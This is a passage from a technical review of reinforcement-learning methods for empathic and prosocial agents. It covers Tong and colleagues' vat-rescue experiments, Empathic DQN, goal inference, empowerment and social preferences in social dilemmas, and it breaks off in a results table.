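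The experiment supports a limited form of the paper's central claim. A term built from the agent's own experience of being trapped can make it free somebody else, even when this slightly worsens its task performance and rescues aren't explicitly rewarded. The experiment doesn't show that perspective-taking produces the concern by itself, because the researchers had given a positive other-regarding weight to every agent that reliably rescued people off its route.

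### How careful the agent is with vats

The evidence on property is weaker, though the penalty works very well in the simplest layout. There, the agent with the full reward took a longer route to avoid damaging the vats, even though nobody had told it to protect them. It left 99.2% of them intact, compared with 3.8% for the agent with only the task reward.

In the C-shaped layout with nobody trapped, the share of intact vats rose only from 0.499 to 0.666. But Tong and colleagues describe the agent as reaching the goal without smashing the vat, and their summary of results lists their method as avoiding side effects, which they define as succeeding in all six layouts. The path they illustrate may well avoid every vat, but the average shows that the agent smashed vats in many episodes.

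Tong and colleagues report that when the C-shaped layout includes a person, the agent breaks only the occupied vat and half of the vats survive, which implies that there are two. If the version without a person also has two, an average survival rate of 0.666 means that the agent broke a vat in about two thirds of its late episodes, compared with practically every episode when it had no penalty.

The table doesn't report the spread between runs, so this average could have come about in more than one way. Two of the six agents may have learned to spare both vats while the other four kept taking the shortcut, which would give almost exactly 0.666. Or each agent may have behaved inconsistently. The difference would matter a good deal to anyone who wanted to use the method, because in the first case the same training procedure produces sometimes a careful agent and sometimes a careless one.

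Tong and colleagues designed the smash-and-detour layout to show care for people and property together. They report that the agent takes the longer way round and strikes from above to avoid breaking the empty vat, exactly as they expected. This care can't be credited to the side-effect penalty, because adding the penalty didn't leave more vats intact. With the full reward, 51.9% of the vats survived, compared with 56.1% with only the task reward and the empathy term. The difference is small and might be chance, so it doesn't show that the penalty does harm.

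The agent is also less careful than the description suggests. With the empathy term and no penalty, it freed the person in every episode, so it broke at least one vat each time. On average, 0.561 of the vats survived, so there must be at least three, because with two no more than half could have survived. If there are three, a careful rescue breaks one and leaves 0.667 intact, while a rescue that also breaks a neighbour leaves 0.333. The average for the full reward was 0.519, so that agent broke an unnecessary vat in roughly 45 of every 100 episodes, compared with about 32 for the agent without the penalty. If there are more than three vats, both figures are higher.

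Tong and colleagues noticed that the penalty makes little difference in layouts with a trapped person. They suggest that leaving vats alone may also be in the other person's interest, so the empathy term already covers it. This fits the mechanism, because both the other person and the agent can reach more situations when the vat is intact. A blow that frees the person should therefore earn slightly less if it also breaks the neighbouring vat.

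The longer route also loses points, because the discount factor makes a later rescue worth less. In the simplified grid used earlier, where release is worth about 45 points, each step of delay loses about 0.45 of a point, while breaking a vat unnecessarily loses a point or two. A detour of a few steps would therefore lose about as much as breaking a vat, which may be why the agents take it only some of the time. Adding the side-effect penalty should make the careful route more attractive, but the results don't show that it did.

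The penalty is useful in this grid mainly when nobody is trapped. The empathy term then has nothing to rate, and an agent relying on it alone breaks almost every vat in the simplest layout (0.007 survive). That is still a good reason to include the penalty, but a narrower one than balancing property against people within a single decision.

### The comparison with Empathic DQN

Tong and colleagues report that Empathic DQN did well at rescuing people in layouts where the occupied vat was close to the shortest route, but poorly where the agent had to make a detour. They conclude that its capacity for empathy isn't strong enough.

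That conclusion depends on a setting that Tong and colleagues do not report. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) gave their agent a "selfishness" parameter that weights its own value against the other's. At 1.0 the method is the same as plain DQN, and close to 0 the agent pursues only its estimate of the other's reward. In their tests, agents with lower selfishness did less harm to a cat in the same room. An Empathic DQN that does not take detours may therefore have its selfishness set too high. Tong and colleagues tried several weights for their own method, and a fair comparison would also have tried several selfishness values for the baseline.

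Empathic DQN also gets a cross on avoiding side effects, but this is little evidence about its quality. Bussmann and colleagues designed it to prevent harm to other agents, and it contains nothing that would protect an unoccupied vat. Empathic DQN with a side-effect penalty would have been a more informative competitor, because the two methods would then have differed mainly in how they rate and reward the other agent's position.

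This matters because random goals are the distinctive part of the proposal. Tong and colleagues argue that an agent that rates others by its own task will go wrong when the others have different tasks. But the person in the vat has no task. They stay where they are whatever happens, and no result in the table depends on what they would do after their release. To test the argument, the experimenters would have to give the other person a goal and compare two agents with otherwise identical rewards, one that rates positions by random goals and one that rates them by its own task. Neither the ablation nor the comparison with Empathic DQN does this.

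### Other weights and another kind of network

Tong and colleagues also varied the weights α, on the side-effect penalty, and β, on the other's estimated welfare. They tried several values between 1 and 20 with the two weights equal, and two settings with unequal weights. The results were nearly the same across weights in most layouts, but in the two layouts with nobody trapped, the agent could still smash vats to save time at a weight of 1. The researchers take these results as evidence that the method is robust.

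The test is fair evidence that the user doesn't have to tune the weights finely within that range. However, raising both weights together only shrinks the task reward, so it would be surprising if the agent stopped helping at the higher settings. Lower weights would be more interesting to test. Rescues already worked at a weight of 1, the lowest tested, so the results don't show at what point the agent begins to walk past people.

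Tong and colleagues also tested the agent with a spiking neural network, whose units pass on brief pulses, somewhat as nerve cells do, instead of continuous numbers. They kept the same layers but replaced the usual units with "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons, which add up their input over time while slowly losing charge, and fire when the total is high enough. The new network also performed well.

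This shows that the intrinsic reward can train more than one kind of network. It isn't separate evidence that the method models empathy well, even though spiking networks resemble the brain more closely. The network only chooses actions, and the 30 sets of Q-values that rate positions work the same way whichever network the agent has.

### What the grid leaves out

The other person is always visible and never moves, so the agent doesn't have to find out whether anyone is in trouble or predict what the person will do next. The grid is also deterministic, which hides the maximum rule's overoptimism.

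The reported rescue rates also come from the end of training, after the agents had spent thousands of episodes in the same layout. Tong and colleagues say that their random rewards make the method more general, but they report no tests of trained agents on unfamiliar arrangements of vats. Such a test would be difficult because an agent has no reliable Q-values for situations outside its experience.

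Helping also reduces the agent's reward only slightly. Near the start of an episode, each extra step lowers it by about 0.02, counting both the step penalty and the later arrival at the goal, so even a ten-step detour would leave most of the goal reward. No layout requires the agent to give up the goal or risk being trapped itself to free someone. The results therefore show that the agent will accept a small loss to help, but not whether it would accept a large one.

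A more serious omission is that the experiments include no case where helping is wrong. The agents do distinguish an occupied vat from an empty one, as the simplest layout clearly shows. But every occupant needs to come out, and breaking the vat does them no harm. The grid has no child hiding in a game, nobody about to climb out unaided, and nobody whom the flying pieces would injure. An agent that freed every confined person regardless of the circumstances would get a perfect score. One would expect an empathy term that responds only to lost options to produce such indiscriminate rescues, and the experiments cannot reveal whether it does.

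Tong and colleagues acknowledge some of this. They describe their environment as insufficiently complex and say the reward doesn't depend on the agent understanding human morality. They propose using harder conflicts and large language models in later work.

Tong and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint on 31 December 2024 and revised it a week later. As of October 2026, no other group appears to have repeated the rescue experiments, although the grid is tiny and the code is public. Even repeating them unchanged would be worthwhile, if only to see the six runs separately.

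The nearest later studies use other environments. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) also has agents judge others' outcomes by what they have learned about their own rewards. It tests this in three cooperation games, and it cites Empathic DQN but not the vat experiments. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) studies food sharing between simple agents that have to keep their internal state in balance. Seeing a partner in need did not by itself lead an agent to share, and sharing became reliable only when the partner's state also affected the agent's own.

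## Other ways to estimate what is good for another agent

An agent that can't ask other agents what they want has to assume something about them. Before Tong and colleagues used random goals, researchers had tried assuming that other agents share the agent's own goals, inferring the other agents' goals from their behaviour, or allowing for many goals at once.

A small example makes these approaches easier to compare. A neighbour waits in a hall of four squares between two locked rooms. The left room has six squares and contains a red token, and the right room has three squares and contains a blue one. A helper outside has time to pull one lever, which opens one door. A red token is worth 10 points to the helper and a blue one is worth nothing. For the neighbour, these values are reversed. To help the neighbour, the helper should therefore open the door to the right room. The neighbour can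 reach the token in either room on its third step if that room's door is opened. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 on that step is worth 8.1.

### Assuming that others want the same things

Empathic DQN, which Bussmann and colleagues proposed in 2019, makes the strongest assumption. The agent constructs a state in which it and the other have changed places, then looks up the best Q-value it could get there, using its own task reward. It has one network for ordinary Q-values and another that chooses its actions. The second network learns towards a mixture:

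target = selfishness × own value + (1 − selfishness) × γ × best Q-value after changing places

In the example, the helper imagines standing in the hall. Opening the left door is worth 8.1 to it and opening the right door is worth nothing, so it opens the left door and the neighbour gets a token it doesn't want. This is a simple case of projection error. Lowering the helper's selfishness only makes it willing to give up more of its own reward to make the same mistake.

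Bussmann and colleagues tested the method where the assumption is more reasonable. In one grid, a robot shares a room with a cat that wanders at random. The robot earns 1 point for every step it survives, up to 500 steps. If they collide, the one that was above or to the right harms the other. Harm to the robot ends the episode. A harmed cat disappears, and because the cat is the only danger in the room, the robot has an incentive to harm it.

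The less selfish robots harmed the cat less, but they also learned more slowly and survived for fewer steps on average. They did eventually learn to stay alive without harming it. This is a harder test of concern than a short detour around a vat, because a robot that spares the cat remains in danger for the rest of the episode.

In a second grid, the robot shares nine batteries with a human who also moves at random. Each agent's first battery is worth 1.0 to it, its second 0.9, and so on. A robot that takes all nine earns 5.4. If it takes five and the human takes four, they earn 4.0 and 3.4, for a total of 7.4. Bussmann and colleagues measured equality as twice the smaller total divided by the sum of both, which gives 0 when the robot takes all nine and 0.92 for the five-four split. Averaged over five runs, equality was highest at a selfishness of 0.5. At 0.25, the robot collected fewer batteries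 than the human.

The robot and the human value batteries identically in this grid, so the experiment doesn't test whether the robot would wrongly assume that others share its goals. The robot may still misjudge the human's abilities, because its Q-values estimate the reward a competent collector could get from the human's position, while the human only wanders. The robot also takes the perspective of others outside its own field of view, which Bussmann and colleagues admit requires omniscience.

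The main limitation, they acknowledge, is that what rewards the agent may not be good for others. A robot may earn a reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, but the same treatment would be bad for a cat. They suggest that the agent project its aversion to physical harm onto many kinds of others but its task-specific rewards onto only a few, and that others be able to signal when its empathy has gone wrong. They add that the agent might have to learn others' rewards from their behaviour to treat them as *they* would like.

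### Working out goals from behaviour

*Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* (Potapov and Rodionov, 2013) describes an early attempt to estimate another agent's values without observing its rewards or actions. Two agents share an environment. In a given state, the empathic agent repeats one action for a while and counts how often that state recurs, then does the same with a different action. The reasoning is that the other agent also influences what happens next and will steer back towards states where it does well. The empathic agent treats the counts as estimates of the other's values and adds them to its own reward.

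In the experiments, the other agent earned almost as much as it did when the helper received the other agent's rewards directly, and more than it did with a selfish partner, but the helper's own reward fell. Potapov and Rodionov also tested whether an agent could detect a second agent by comparing how compactly it could describe its history with and without one in the model. The two-agent description is longer at first because it has to include the second agent's rewards and decision rule, but it becomes shorter once the history is long enough.

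In the example, a helper using visit counts would open the left and right doors for many rounds each and see which brings the neighbour back more often. It would probably settle on the better door, but the neighbour would have to put up with all the rounds spent on the other. The helper can also mistake being somewhere for wanting to be there. A person stuck in a vat is in it at every step, so the counts would wrongly suggest a strong preference for the vat.

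The more common technique is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner observes behaviour and searches for a reward function that would make it sensible. *EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2023) describes "sympathy-based" agents that some of the same researchers built with this technique in 2022. Such an agent infers the other agent's rewards and maximizes a weighted average of those and its own. The weight depends on both agents' Q-values, whereas in Tong and colleagues' formula it is fixed.

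With this approach, a helper that has watched the neighbour go past red tokens to reach blue ones opens the right door. However, the helper can't infer the scale of the neighbour's rewards from behaviour, because multiplying them all by ten wouldn't change what the neighbour does. The scale matters when the helper adds the inferred rewards to its own, since multiplying them by ten has the same effect as multiplying the other-regarding weight by ten.

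The sympathy-based agents rescale the inferred rewards so that their absolute values have the same sum as those of the agent's own rewards. This does not correct errors in the proportions between rewards. Suppose the agent's own rewards are 10 for a pellet and −1 for a step, and it infers 2 and −20 for the other agent. Rescaling turns the inferred rewards into 1 and −10, so the agent still estimates that saving a step matters ten times as much to the other agent as eating a pellet.

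In one game tested by Senadeera and colleagues in 2023, the sympathy-based agent inferred large penalties for steps and button presses but failed to infer that being harmed was bad for the other agent. It then harmed the other agent about as often as a selfish agent did. In two further games, pressing a button opened a door for the other agent. The inferred reward for the press was strongly positive in one layout and slightly negative in the other, although the press helped the other agent about as much in both.

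### Reading behaviour through one's own policy

An agent can narrow down why someone behaved as they did by asking what would have made it behave the same way itself. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) called their version of this Self Other-Modeling in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The agent's network chooses an action from the state, the agent's own goal and a guess at the other's goal. To improve the guess, the agent runs the same network from the other's position with the two goals swapped. It then adjusts the guess to make the predicted action match what the other did, usually ten times per step of the game.

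The first test of the method used a grid with 12 coins in three colours. Each of two players has a goal colour and can't see the other's. Both receive the same reward, which rises with the square of the number of coins collected in either player's colour and falls with the square of the number collected in the third. Agents using the method learned to collect more coins of their partner's colour than of the third colour. Agents that didn't explicitly guess their partner's goal collected equal numbers of the two, even when they could predict their partner's next move about half the time.

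Across three games, the agents identified the other's goal correctly in roughly 60 to 80% of episodes. Compared with other methods, they did worst in a game where one player has to hold a door open for the other, because an agent can use its own policy to understand only the roles it has learned to play. Raileanu and colleagues also ran a competitive game with enough ingredients for only one player to finish a recipe. Inferring the opponent's goal helped the agent take what its opponent needed, and it won about 75 to 80% of games against agents that did not make this inference. The agents in the coin game helped because helping increased their shared reward.

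Given a motive to help, a helper of this kind would open the right door, but only if it had practised collecting blue tokens as well as red ones. A helper that had only practised collecting red tokens could not usefully predict how an agent collecting blue ones would move.

EMOTE, which Senadeera and colleagues proposed in 2023, removes this requirement. The agent keeps its own goal and imagines a different scene, in which that goal would lead it to act as the other agent did. In the example, the helper has seen the neighbour walk right towards a blue token, with a red one on the left. In the neighbour's place, the helper would have gone left. A neural network called the Imagination Network therefore learns to alter the scene so that the red token is on the right, and the helper evaluates the altered scene with its ordinary Q-values. The helper then estimates that reaching blue is as good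 for the neighbour as reaching red is for itself, so it opens the right door.

The repainting should make the agent's preferred action in the imagined scene match the other agent's observed action. It should also change the scene as little as possible, for example by leaving walls as walls. These aims conflict, which can make training unstable. One benefit is that people can check what the agent has concluded by looking at the imagined scene.

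Senadeera and colleagues added this network to their sympathy-based agent and tested it in four games. In two of them, the learner loses 1 point for opening a door for the other agent, and in the other two it earns 10 points for harming the other agent. With the network, the learner harmed the other agent less often than a selfish agent or the original sympathy-based agent did. Hand-written rules for translating the scene reduced harm further than the network's learned translation did.

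The network did learn one translation that wasn't about colour. In the harmful games, a button determines which agent can harm the other. In the first of these games, the imagined status averaged 0.76 when the button's status was 0 and the other agent was the dangerous one, and 0.24 when the button's status was 1. The learner had connected the other agent's behaviour when threatened with its own in the same situation. The hand-written rules swapped the two statuses exactly, which is how Senadeera and colleagues explain the lower rate of harm under those rules.

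EMOTE also puts the other agent's rewards on the same scale as the agent's own, but only by assuming that the scales match. If a blue token is worth only 1 point to the neighbour, and the neighbour wants nothing else, it will walk towards blue just as directly, and the helper will still value the neighbour's access to the token at 8.1. The helper still projects the strength of its own preferences onto the neighbour, even though it no longer projects which objects it prefers. The translation can also attach value to the wrong object. In one layout, the button stood in front of a door that the other agent was trying to get through, and the network sometimes translated the button into food.

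### Allowing for many possible goals

All of these inferences need a record of what the other has done. *Be Considerate*, the 2021 paper, starts instead from a list of value functions that others might have, each with a probability. The agent performs its task, and on finishing it receives an extra reward that depends on the state it leaves behind:

extra reward = caring coefficient × γ × sum over V of P(V) × V(final state)

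Each V on the list could belong to a different person, or the whole list could describe one person whose goal is uncertain. The caring coefficient sets how much weight the agent gives to others. The agent receives this reward only at the end, so it might put off finishing if it expects to leave others badly off. The paper proves that an optimal agent will still finish if every step gives it a negative reward, it doesn't discount later rewards, and it can always reach an end.

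If the helper thinks there is an 80% chance that the neighbour wants blue, opening the right door is worth 0.8 × 8.1 = 6.48 and opening the left door is worth 0.2 × 8.1 = 1.62. At 50%, the two doors are worth the same. How good the help is depends entirely on these probabilities, which somebody has to supply.

The paper offers two more cautious versions, but an agent using either one would not open a door here. The first considers only the worst case on the list. Whichever door the agent opens, the neighbour might have wanted the other token, so the worst case is always zero. The second penalizes making anyone worse off than at the start but gives no credit for making them better off. It is the safest version for bystanders, but like the side-effect penalty, it gives the agent no reason to rescue a child who is already in a vat.

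A follow-up paper, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024), gives an example with separate coefficients for different people. An agent and Bob are both heading for an exit, and the shortest way runs through Alice's flowers. Each of them loses 1 point per step, and Alice loses 20 if someone tramples her garden. If the agent's coefficient for Alice is 1, it walks round the garden. If the coefficient is 10, the agent also builds a fence, losing 50 points itself, because Bob trampling the garden would now count as a loss of 200. Bob then has to take the long way too. The agent gives Bob's welfare the same weight as its own in both cases, but in the second case that weight is much smaller than Alice's.

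### Counting options

An agent that has no record of others' behaviour and no list of their likely goals can still try to leave them with more options. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) reward a helper only for the "choice" of another agent, the leader, measured most simply as the number of states the leader can reach within a given number of steps. They justify this with a result by Turner and others that, for most possible reward functions, the best policy favours states with more options.

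In the two-room example, counting options leads the helper to open the wrong door. Opening the left room gives the neighbour ten squares to walk on, including the hall, while opening the right room gives it only seven. The random goals of Tong and colleagues lead to the same choice, with values of about 91 for the left room and 87.5 for the right by the earlier arithmetic. Counting options works best when the helper can provide one option without withholding another. If the helper had time to pull both levers, for example, either method would lead it to open both doors, and the neighbour would get its blue token without the helper having to know that it wanted one.

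The helper's behavior also depends on how far it looks ahead. In one of Franzmeyer and colleagues' grids, the leader can reach an apple only if the helper stands on a switch that holds a door open. The helper learned to do this with a long look-ahead and a high discount factor, but not when both were low. In another grid, the leader could reach the apple unaided, but the apple was in a dead end. A helper with a short look-ahead and a high discount factor stood in the entrance and kept the leader out, because a dead end offers few options. This was much worse for the leader than having no helper.

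For larger environments they used a measure that takes less computation, the entropy of the leader's next action. It is high when the leader might do many different things. In a foraging game where two agents have to stand beside an apple together, this entropy averaged 19.1% of its maximum when the leader had a randomly acting partner and 55.3% when it had a cooperative one. The leader's normalized reward was 4.0% with the random partner and 94.3% with the cooperative one. Helpers trained on the measure alone did about as well as helpers that received the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three helpers protecting a leader did better than helpers trained on the leader's reward, perhaps because the measure gave them feedback at every step instead of only when someone caught the leader.

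Entropy can also be misleading, because an agent that knows exactly what it wants is predictable. Suppose the right door is open and the neighbour moves towards the blue token with a probability of 97% and makes each of the other three moves with a probability of 1%. The entropy is 0.24 bits out of a possible 2. If the door stays shut and the neighbour wanders without a goal, the entropy is the full 2 bits. A helper that maximizes entropy would therefore avoid opening the right door. Maximizing entropy worked in the foraging game because a leader without help waited beside an apple, which is also predictable.

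Empowerment is a related measure, but it counts only the futures that a person's own actions can bring about. A passenger on a coach tour will see many towns, yet has little empowerment if the driver decides where to go. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment and tested the method with real people. Such an assistant clears a path instead of carrying the person to a destination. The method did not outperform an assistant that knew the person's goal.

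Franzmeyer and colleagues ran this method on their two grids with look-aheads of 1, 3 and 12 steps. The helper opened the door only with a look-ahead of 3 steps and stayed out of the leader's way only with a look-ahead of 1, so no setting worked in both grids. They suspect the failure comes from the method's approximation, which mixes in the helper's own empowerment.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) continues this work and describes a more basic risk. Pursuing one goal can limit a person's capacity to pursue others, so an assistant that maximizes empowerment may work against the goal the person has chosen. For example, it would be unhelpful to someone who wants to sell their car and move to an island.

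### What each estimate costs

The table shows which door each method opens in the example and what the helper needs in order to use it.

| Basis of the estimate | Door | What the helper needs | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own Q-values after changing places, Bussmann and colleagues | Left | The neighbour's position | Little extra computation, but wrong when tastes differ |
| Visit counts, Potapov and Rodionov | Right | Many rounds with each door | The neighbour bears the failed trials |
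| Inverse reinforcement learning, the 2022 sympathy-based agents | Right | A record of the neighbour's choices | The scale of the inferred rewards is arbitrary |
| Own policy with another goal, Raileanu and colleagues | Right | The neighbour's moves and practice with every possible goal | Longer training, with extra optimization at every step |
| Imagined scene, Senadeera and colleagues | Right | A record of the neighbour's states and actions | One more network for every agent it models |
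| Average over possible goals, *Be Considerate* | The one more likely to be wanted | Value functions and their probabilities | Somebody has to supply both |
| Reachable states, Franzmeyer and colleagues | Left | Observations of how the neighbour moves | Sensitive to the look-ahead |
| Empowerment, Du and colleagues | Left | A simulator and the neighbour's possible actions | Heavy computation in large environments |

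These helpers can all act without seeing the neighbour's actual rewards, but Raileanu and colleagues trained their cooperative agents on a reward that included the partner's goal. Franzmeyer and colleagues calculated the helper's reward in their larger games directly from the leader's policy, which a helper would normally have to estimate.

The methods that reliably open the right door all require earlier observations of the neighbour's choices, so they can't be used for a stranger. Someone trapped in a vat also reveals very little by moving about. Tong and colleagues' method, which uses random goals, doesn't require these observations.

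### Helping one person at another's expense

Research since 2025 has examined how assistants affect people they aren't trying to help. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed an assistant, a user and a bystander on 5 by 5 grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal, which reappears elsewhere once they reach it. The assistant learns either to maximize the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and further it. Neither objective gives any weight to the bystander.

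The researchers measured how much the bystander's actions influenced its position three steps later, and compared this with the same measure when the assistant acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each type of assistant. An assistant that could push and pull adjacent boxes reduced the bystander's influence in 56% of layouts when it maximized the user's empowerment, and in 61% when it pursued the user's inferred goal. For an assistant that could move any box from anywhere, the figures were 31% and 58%. When it could also freeze the bystander for three steps, they were 27% and 96%.

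Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant pursuing an inferred goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander to stop them. The assistant that calculates the user's empowerment has less reason to do this, because its calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random. A more specific estimate of what the user wants did not protect the bystander, and it was associated with far more harm when the assistant could freeze people.

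In one layout, the bystander starts in a corner behind a box. The assistant could move the box but leaves it there, because the user's goal never appears in that corner. This counts as disempowerment only because the baseline is an assistant that moves boxes at random, which sometimes frees the bystander by accident. With the do-nothing baseline that Tong and colleagues use, leaving the bystander behind the box would count as no effect. The percentages therefore include some failures to help as well as active obstruction.

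Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's with equal weight. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the change increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. The method requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take, which becomes less realistic as the number of bystanders grows. The researchers chose the equal weights themselves, and they say there is no ground truth about whom an assistant should prioritize.

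## Using one's own reward model in social dilemmas

Most of the helpers described so far helped agents that could do little to exploit them. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse when everyone does so, and an agent that makes sacrifices may end up working for others that never make any. Mohamed and colleagues used three social dilemmas to test agents that judge others by their own rewards.

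The Escape Room game from *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) has a lever and a door. At each step, every agent stays put, pulls the lever or goes to the door. An agent loses 1 point for pulling the lever. If at least half of the agents pull it in the same step, the door opens and every agent at the door earns 10 points. With five agents, the best possible total is 17, because three lose a point each at the lever and two earn 10 each at the door. An agent that considers only its own reward learns not to pull the lever, since pulling it can only earn points for others.

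In Clean Up, five agents earn 1 point for each apple they eat. Apples stop growing when too much waste builds up in a nearby river. An agent has to leave the orchard to clean the river and earns nothing for it. In Commons Harvest, seven agents share an orchard where apples regrow faster when more apples remain nearby and never regrow when none do. Whoever eats the last apples in a patch gains a few points, but everyone loses the patch. Agents can also fire a beam that takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target.

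### Social preferences that use others' rewards

Researchers often get learning agents to cooperate in these games by giving each one a social preference, a term in its objective that depends on how the others are doing. The simplest is prosocial reward-sharing, as in Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*:

utility = (1 − α) × own reward + α × partner's reward

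An agent with α at 0 is selfish, and one with α at 0.5 counts both rewards equally. Suppose that in a Stag Hunt, a joint hunt gives each agent 2 points, foraging always gives 1, and an agent that hunts alone loses 3. A selfish agent should hunt only if it is at least 80% sure that its partner will. With α at 0.5, the threshold falls to 40% because the agent also counts the harm to a partner who hunts alone. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that making just one of the two agents prosocial enough will lead both to hunt. They also warned that in a social dilemma the partner may exploit a prosocial agent.

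Inequity aversion penalizes differences. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted it from behavioural economics:

utility = own reward − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which others are behind)

In each average, an agent on the other side of the comparison counts as zero. Since two agents rarely eat an apple at the same moment, the formula compares running totals in which older rewards gradually fade:

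running total = γλ × previous running total + latest reward

Here γ is the discount factor and λ is a second number between 0 and 1 that makes old rewards fade faster. Suppose an agent's running total is 8 and the other four have 8, 8, 0 and 0. Its average lead is 4, so with β at 0.05 it loses 0.2 points at every step until the gap narrows.

Hughes and colleagues describe the α term as a simple model of envy and the β term as one of guilt. Guilt worked in Clean Up, where two agents in each group of five came to clean consistently. Envy worked better in their harvesting game. Even one envious agent could protect the orchard by firing at those who overharvested, although the resulting fines greatly reduced the group's reward.

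The third preference, social value orientation, comes from social psychology. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a target for how reward should be divided, expressed as an angle:

angle = arctan(others' average reward / own reward)

utility = own reward − w × |target angle − actual angle|

The weight w scales the penalty for departing from the target. The angle is 45° when the agent and the others earn the same, 0° when the agent gets everything and 90° when the others get everything. Mohamed and colleagues use a simpler version, which adds α × (cos φ × own running total + sin φ × others' average running total) to the agent's reward. With φ at 45°, this version weights both totals equally but doesn't penalize an unequal division.

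All three preferences need the other agents' rewards as input. A simulation can easily provide these, but an agent outside one would rarely have them. Competing car manufacturers, for example, have no reason to let their cars share objectives with one another. Hughes and colleagues mention privacy as a reason not to train agents on the group's total reward, yet they let their own agents observe every player's smoothed rewards. Agents with this information don't have to estimate anyone's welfare. Their success therefore shows what a motive to help can achieve, but not whether perspective-taking could provide the estimates.

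Even accurate rewards can mislead when agents' circumstances differ. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) give the example of two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If that prisoner betrays a partner who stays silent, the betrayer gets five years and the partner three. An agent that compared only the sentences would treat the betrayer as having lost out.

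### Estimating rewards from one's own experience

Mohamed and colleagues keep the social preferences but change where the rewards come from. Each agent uses only its own experience to train a reward model, a small neural network that predicts a reward from an observation, an action and the next observation. The agent then gives the model these inputs from another agent, and the model returns the reward the agent would have expected in the other's position. If eating an apple has earned the agent 1 point, it will credit a neighbour with about 1 point for eating one. The agent keeps a running total of these predictions for each of the others and uses the totals in its social preference.

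The method of Tong and colleagues estimates what an agent could achieve from another's position, whereas the reward model rates what has just happened to the other agent. Both depend on relevant experience. An agent that only cleans may forget what an apple is worth, so each agent stores up to 2,048 of its own rewarded experiences and continues to train on them. The social preference is off for the first 20,000 steps while the reward model learns.

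During training, the agent receives the others' observations and actions, which is more than it would get by watching them from outside. In the main tests this gives it little extra information, because every agent can see the whole map. A stronger assumption is that all agents earn the same reward for the same events, so an agent with a good enough model of its own reward can also work out everyone else's. The main tests can therefore show that agents don't need direct access to each other's rewards, but not that an agent can understand another whose rewards differ from its own.

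The agent can use the estimates in two parts of learning, the reward and the policy update. It adds the social preference to its reward, as in earlier methods. The policy update makes some actions more likely and others less. Normally an action becomes more likely if things went better for the agent than its critic, a learned estimate of future reward, had predicted. In the modified update, the agent also applies its own reward model and critic to the others' experiences, and how well things went for them affects how much credit its action gets. If an agent strips a patch of apples, its critic gives lower values to the others' positions, and the action loses credit even though the agent ate.

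### The look-ahead

A running total includes only past rewards, so Mohamed and colleagues tested a version that adds a look-ahead:

estimated outcome = running total + w × γ × V(the other's next observation)

V is the critic's estimate of the return the agent could expect in the other's position, and w puts that value on the same scale as the running total. Empathic DQN similarly applies an agent's own value estimates to another's position.

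In Escape Room, cooperation may not start without the look-ahead term. Once the agents have learned to leave the lever alone, the door stays shut and nobody earns the 10 points. The reward model then has no benefit to detect, so a preference for others' rewards has no effect, whatever its weight. When Mohamed and colleagues added the prosocial preference to the reward without a look-ahead, the group's total stayed at 0. The critic can assign different values to different positions before anyone earns the reward, and this was enough to get the agents to start pulling the lever.

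The weight on others' reward still has to be large enough. With both social value orientation in the reward and look-ahead, the agents reached only about half of the optimum. Mohamed and colleagues explain that tuning had selected a weight too small for the estimated benefit to others to make up for what an agent lost by using the lever.

Inequity-averse agents in groups of three to twelve reached the optimum in Escape Room without the look-ahead, probably because their preference also responds to others' losses. An agent that stays put while others lose points at the lever is ahead of them, and it can reduce the gap by pulling too.

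In Clean Up, the look-ahead addresses a different problem. An agent that has been cleaning has eaten few apples and appears to be far behind, although its work will soon make apples grow. An agent with a strong aversion to being ahead may respond by not eating, which wastes the apples. When Mohamed and colleagues added the look-ahead, the inequity-averse agents' harvest roughly doubled. *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes a related criticism: inequity aversion treats two agents with equal rewards alike even if only one helped to produce those rewards. The method in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) also accounts for expected future returns, but it still requires access to the other agents' rewards.

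The look-ahead can also reduce output. When the reward included the prosocial preference, the look-ahead lowered the Clean Up harvest by about 290 apples, perhaps because agents got credit for benefits to others that had not yet happened.

### Who does the work

Mohamed and colleagues used a few trial runs to find the settings that gave each method the highest group total, then trained new agents with those settings in eight further runs. The table gives the average group total per episode and, for Clean Up and Commons Harvest, the return of the agent that earned the least.

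| Preference and source of others' rewards | Escape Room total | Clean Up total | Clean Up poorest | Commons Harvest total | Commons Harvest poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No social preference | −0.3 | 248 | 5.4 | 211 | 27.9 |
| Prosocial, true rewards | 17.0 | 1,530 | 0.0 | 657 | 0.6 |
| Prosocial, own model in policy update | 15.7 | 1,286 | 83.1 | 416 | 8.5 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 17.0 | 964 | 95.9 | −1,935 | −771 |
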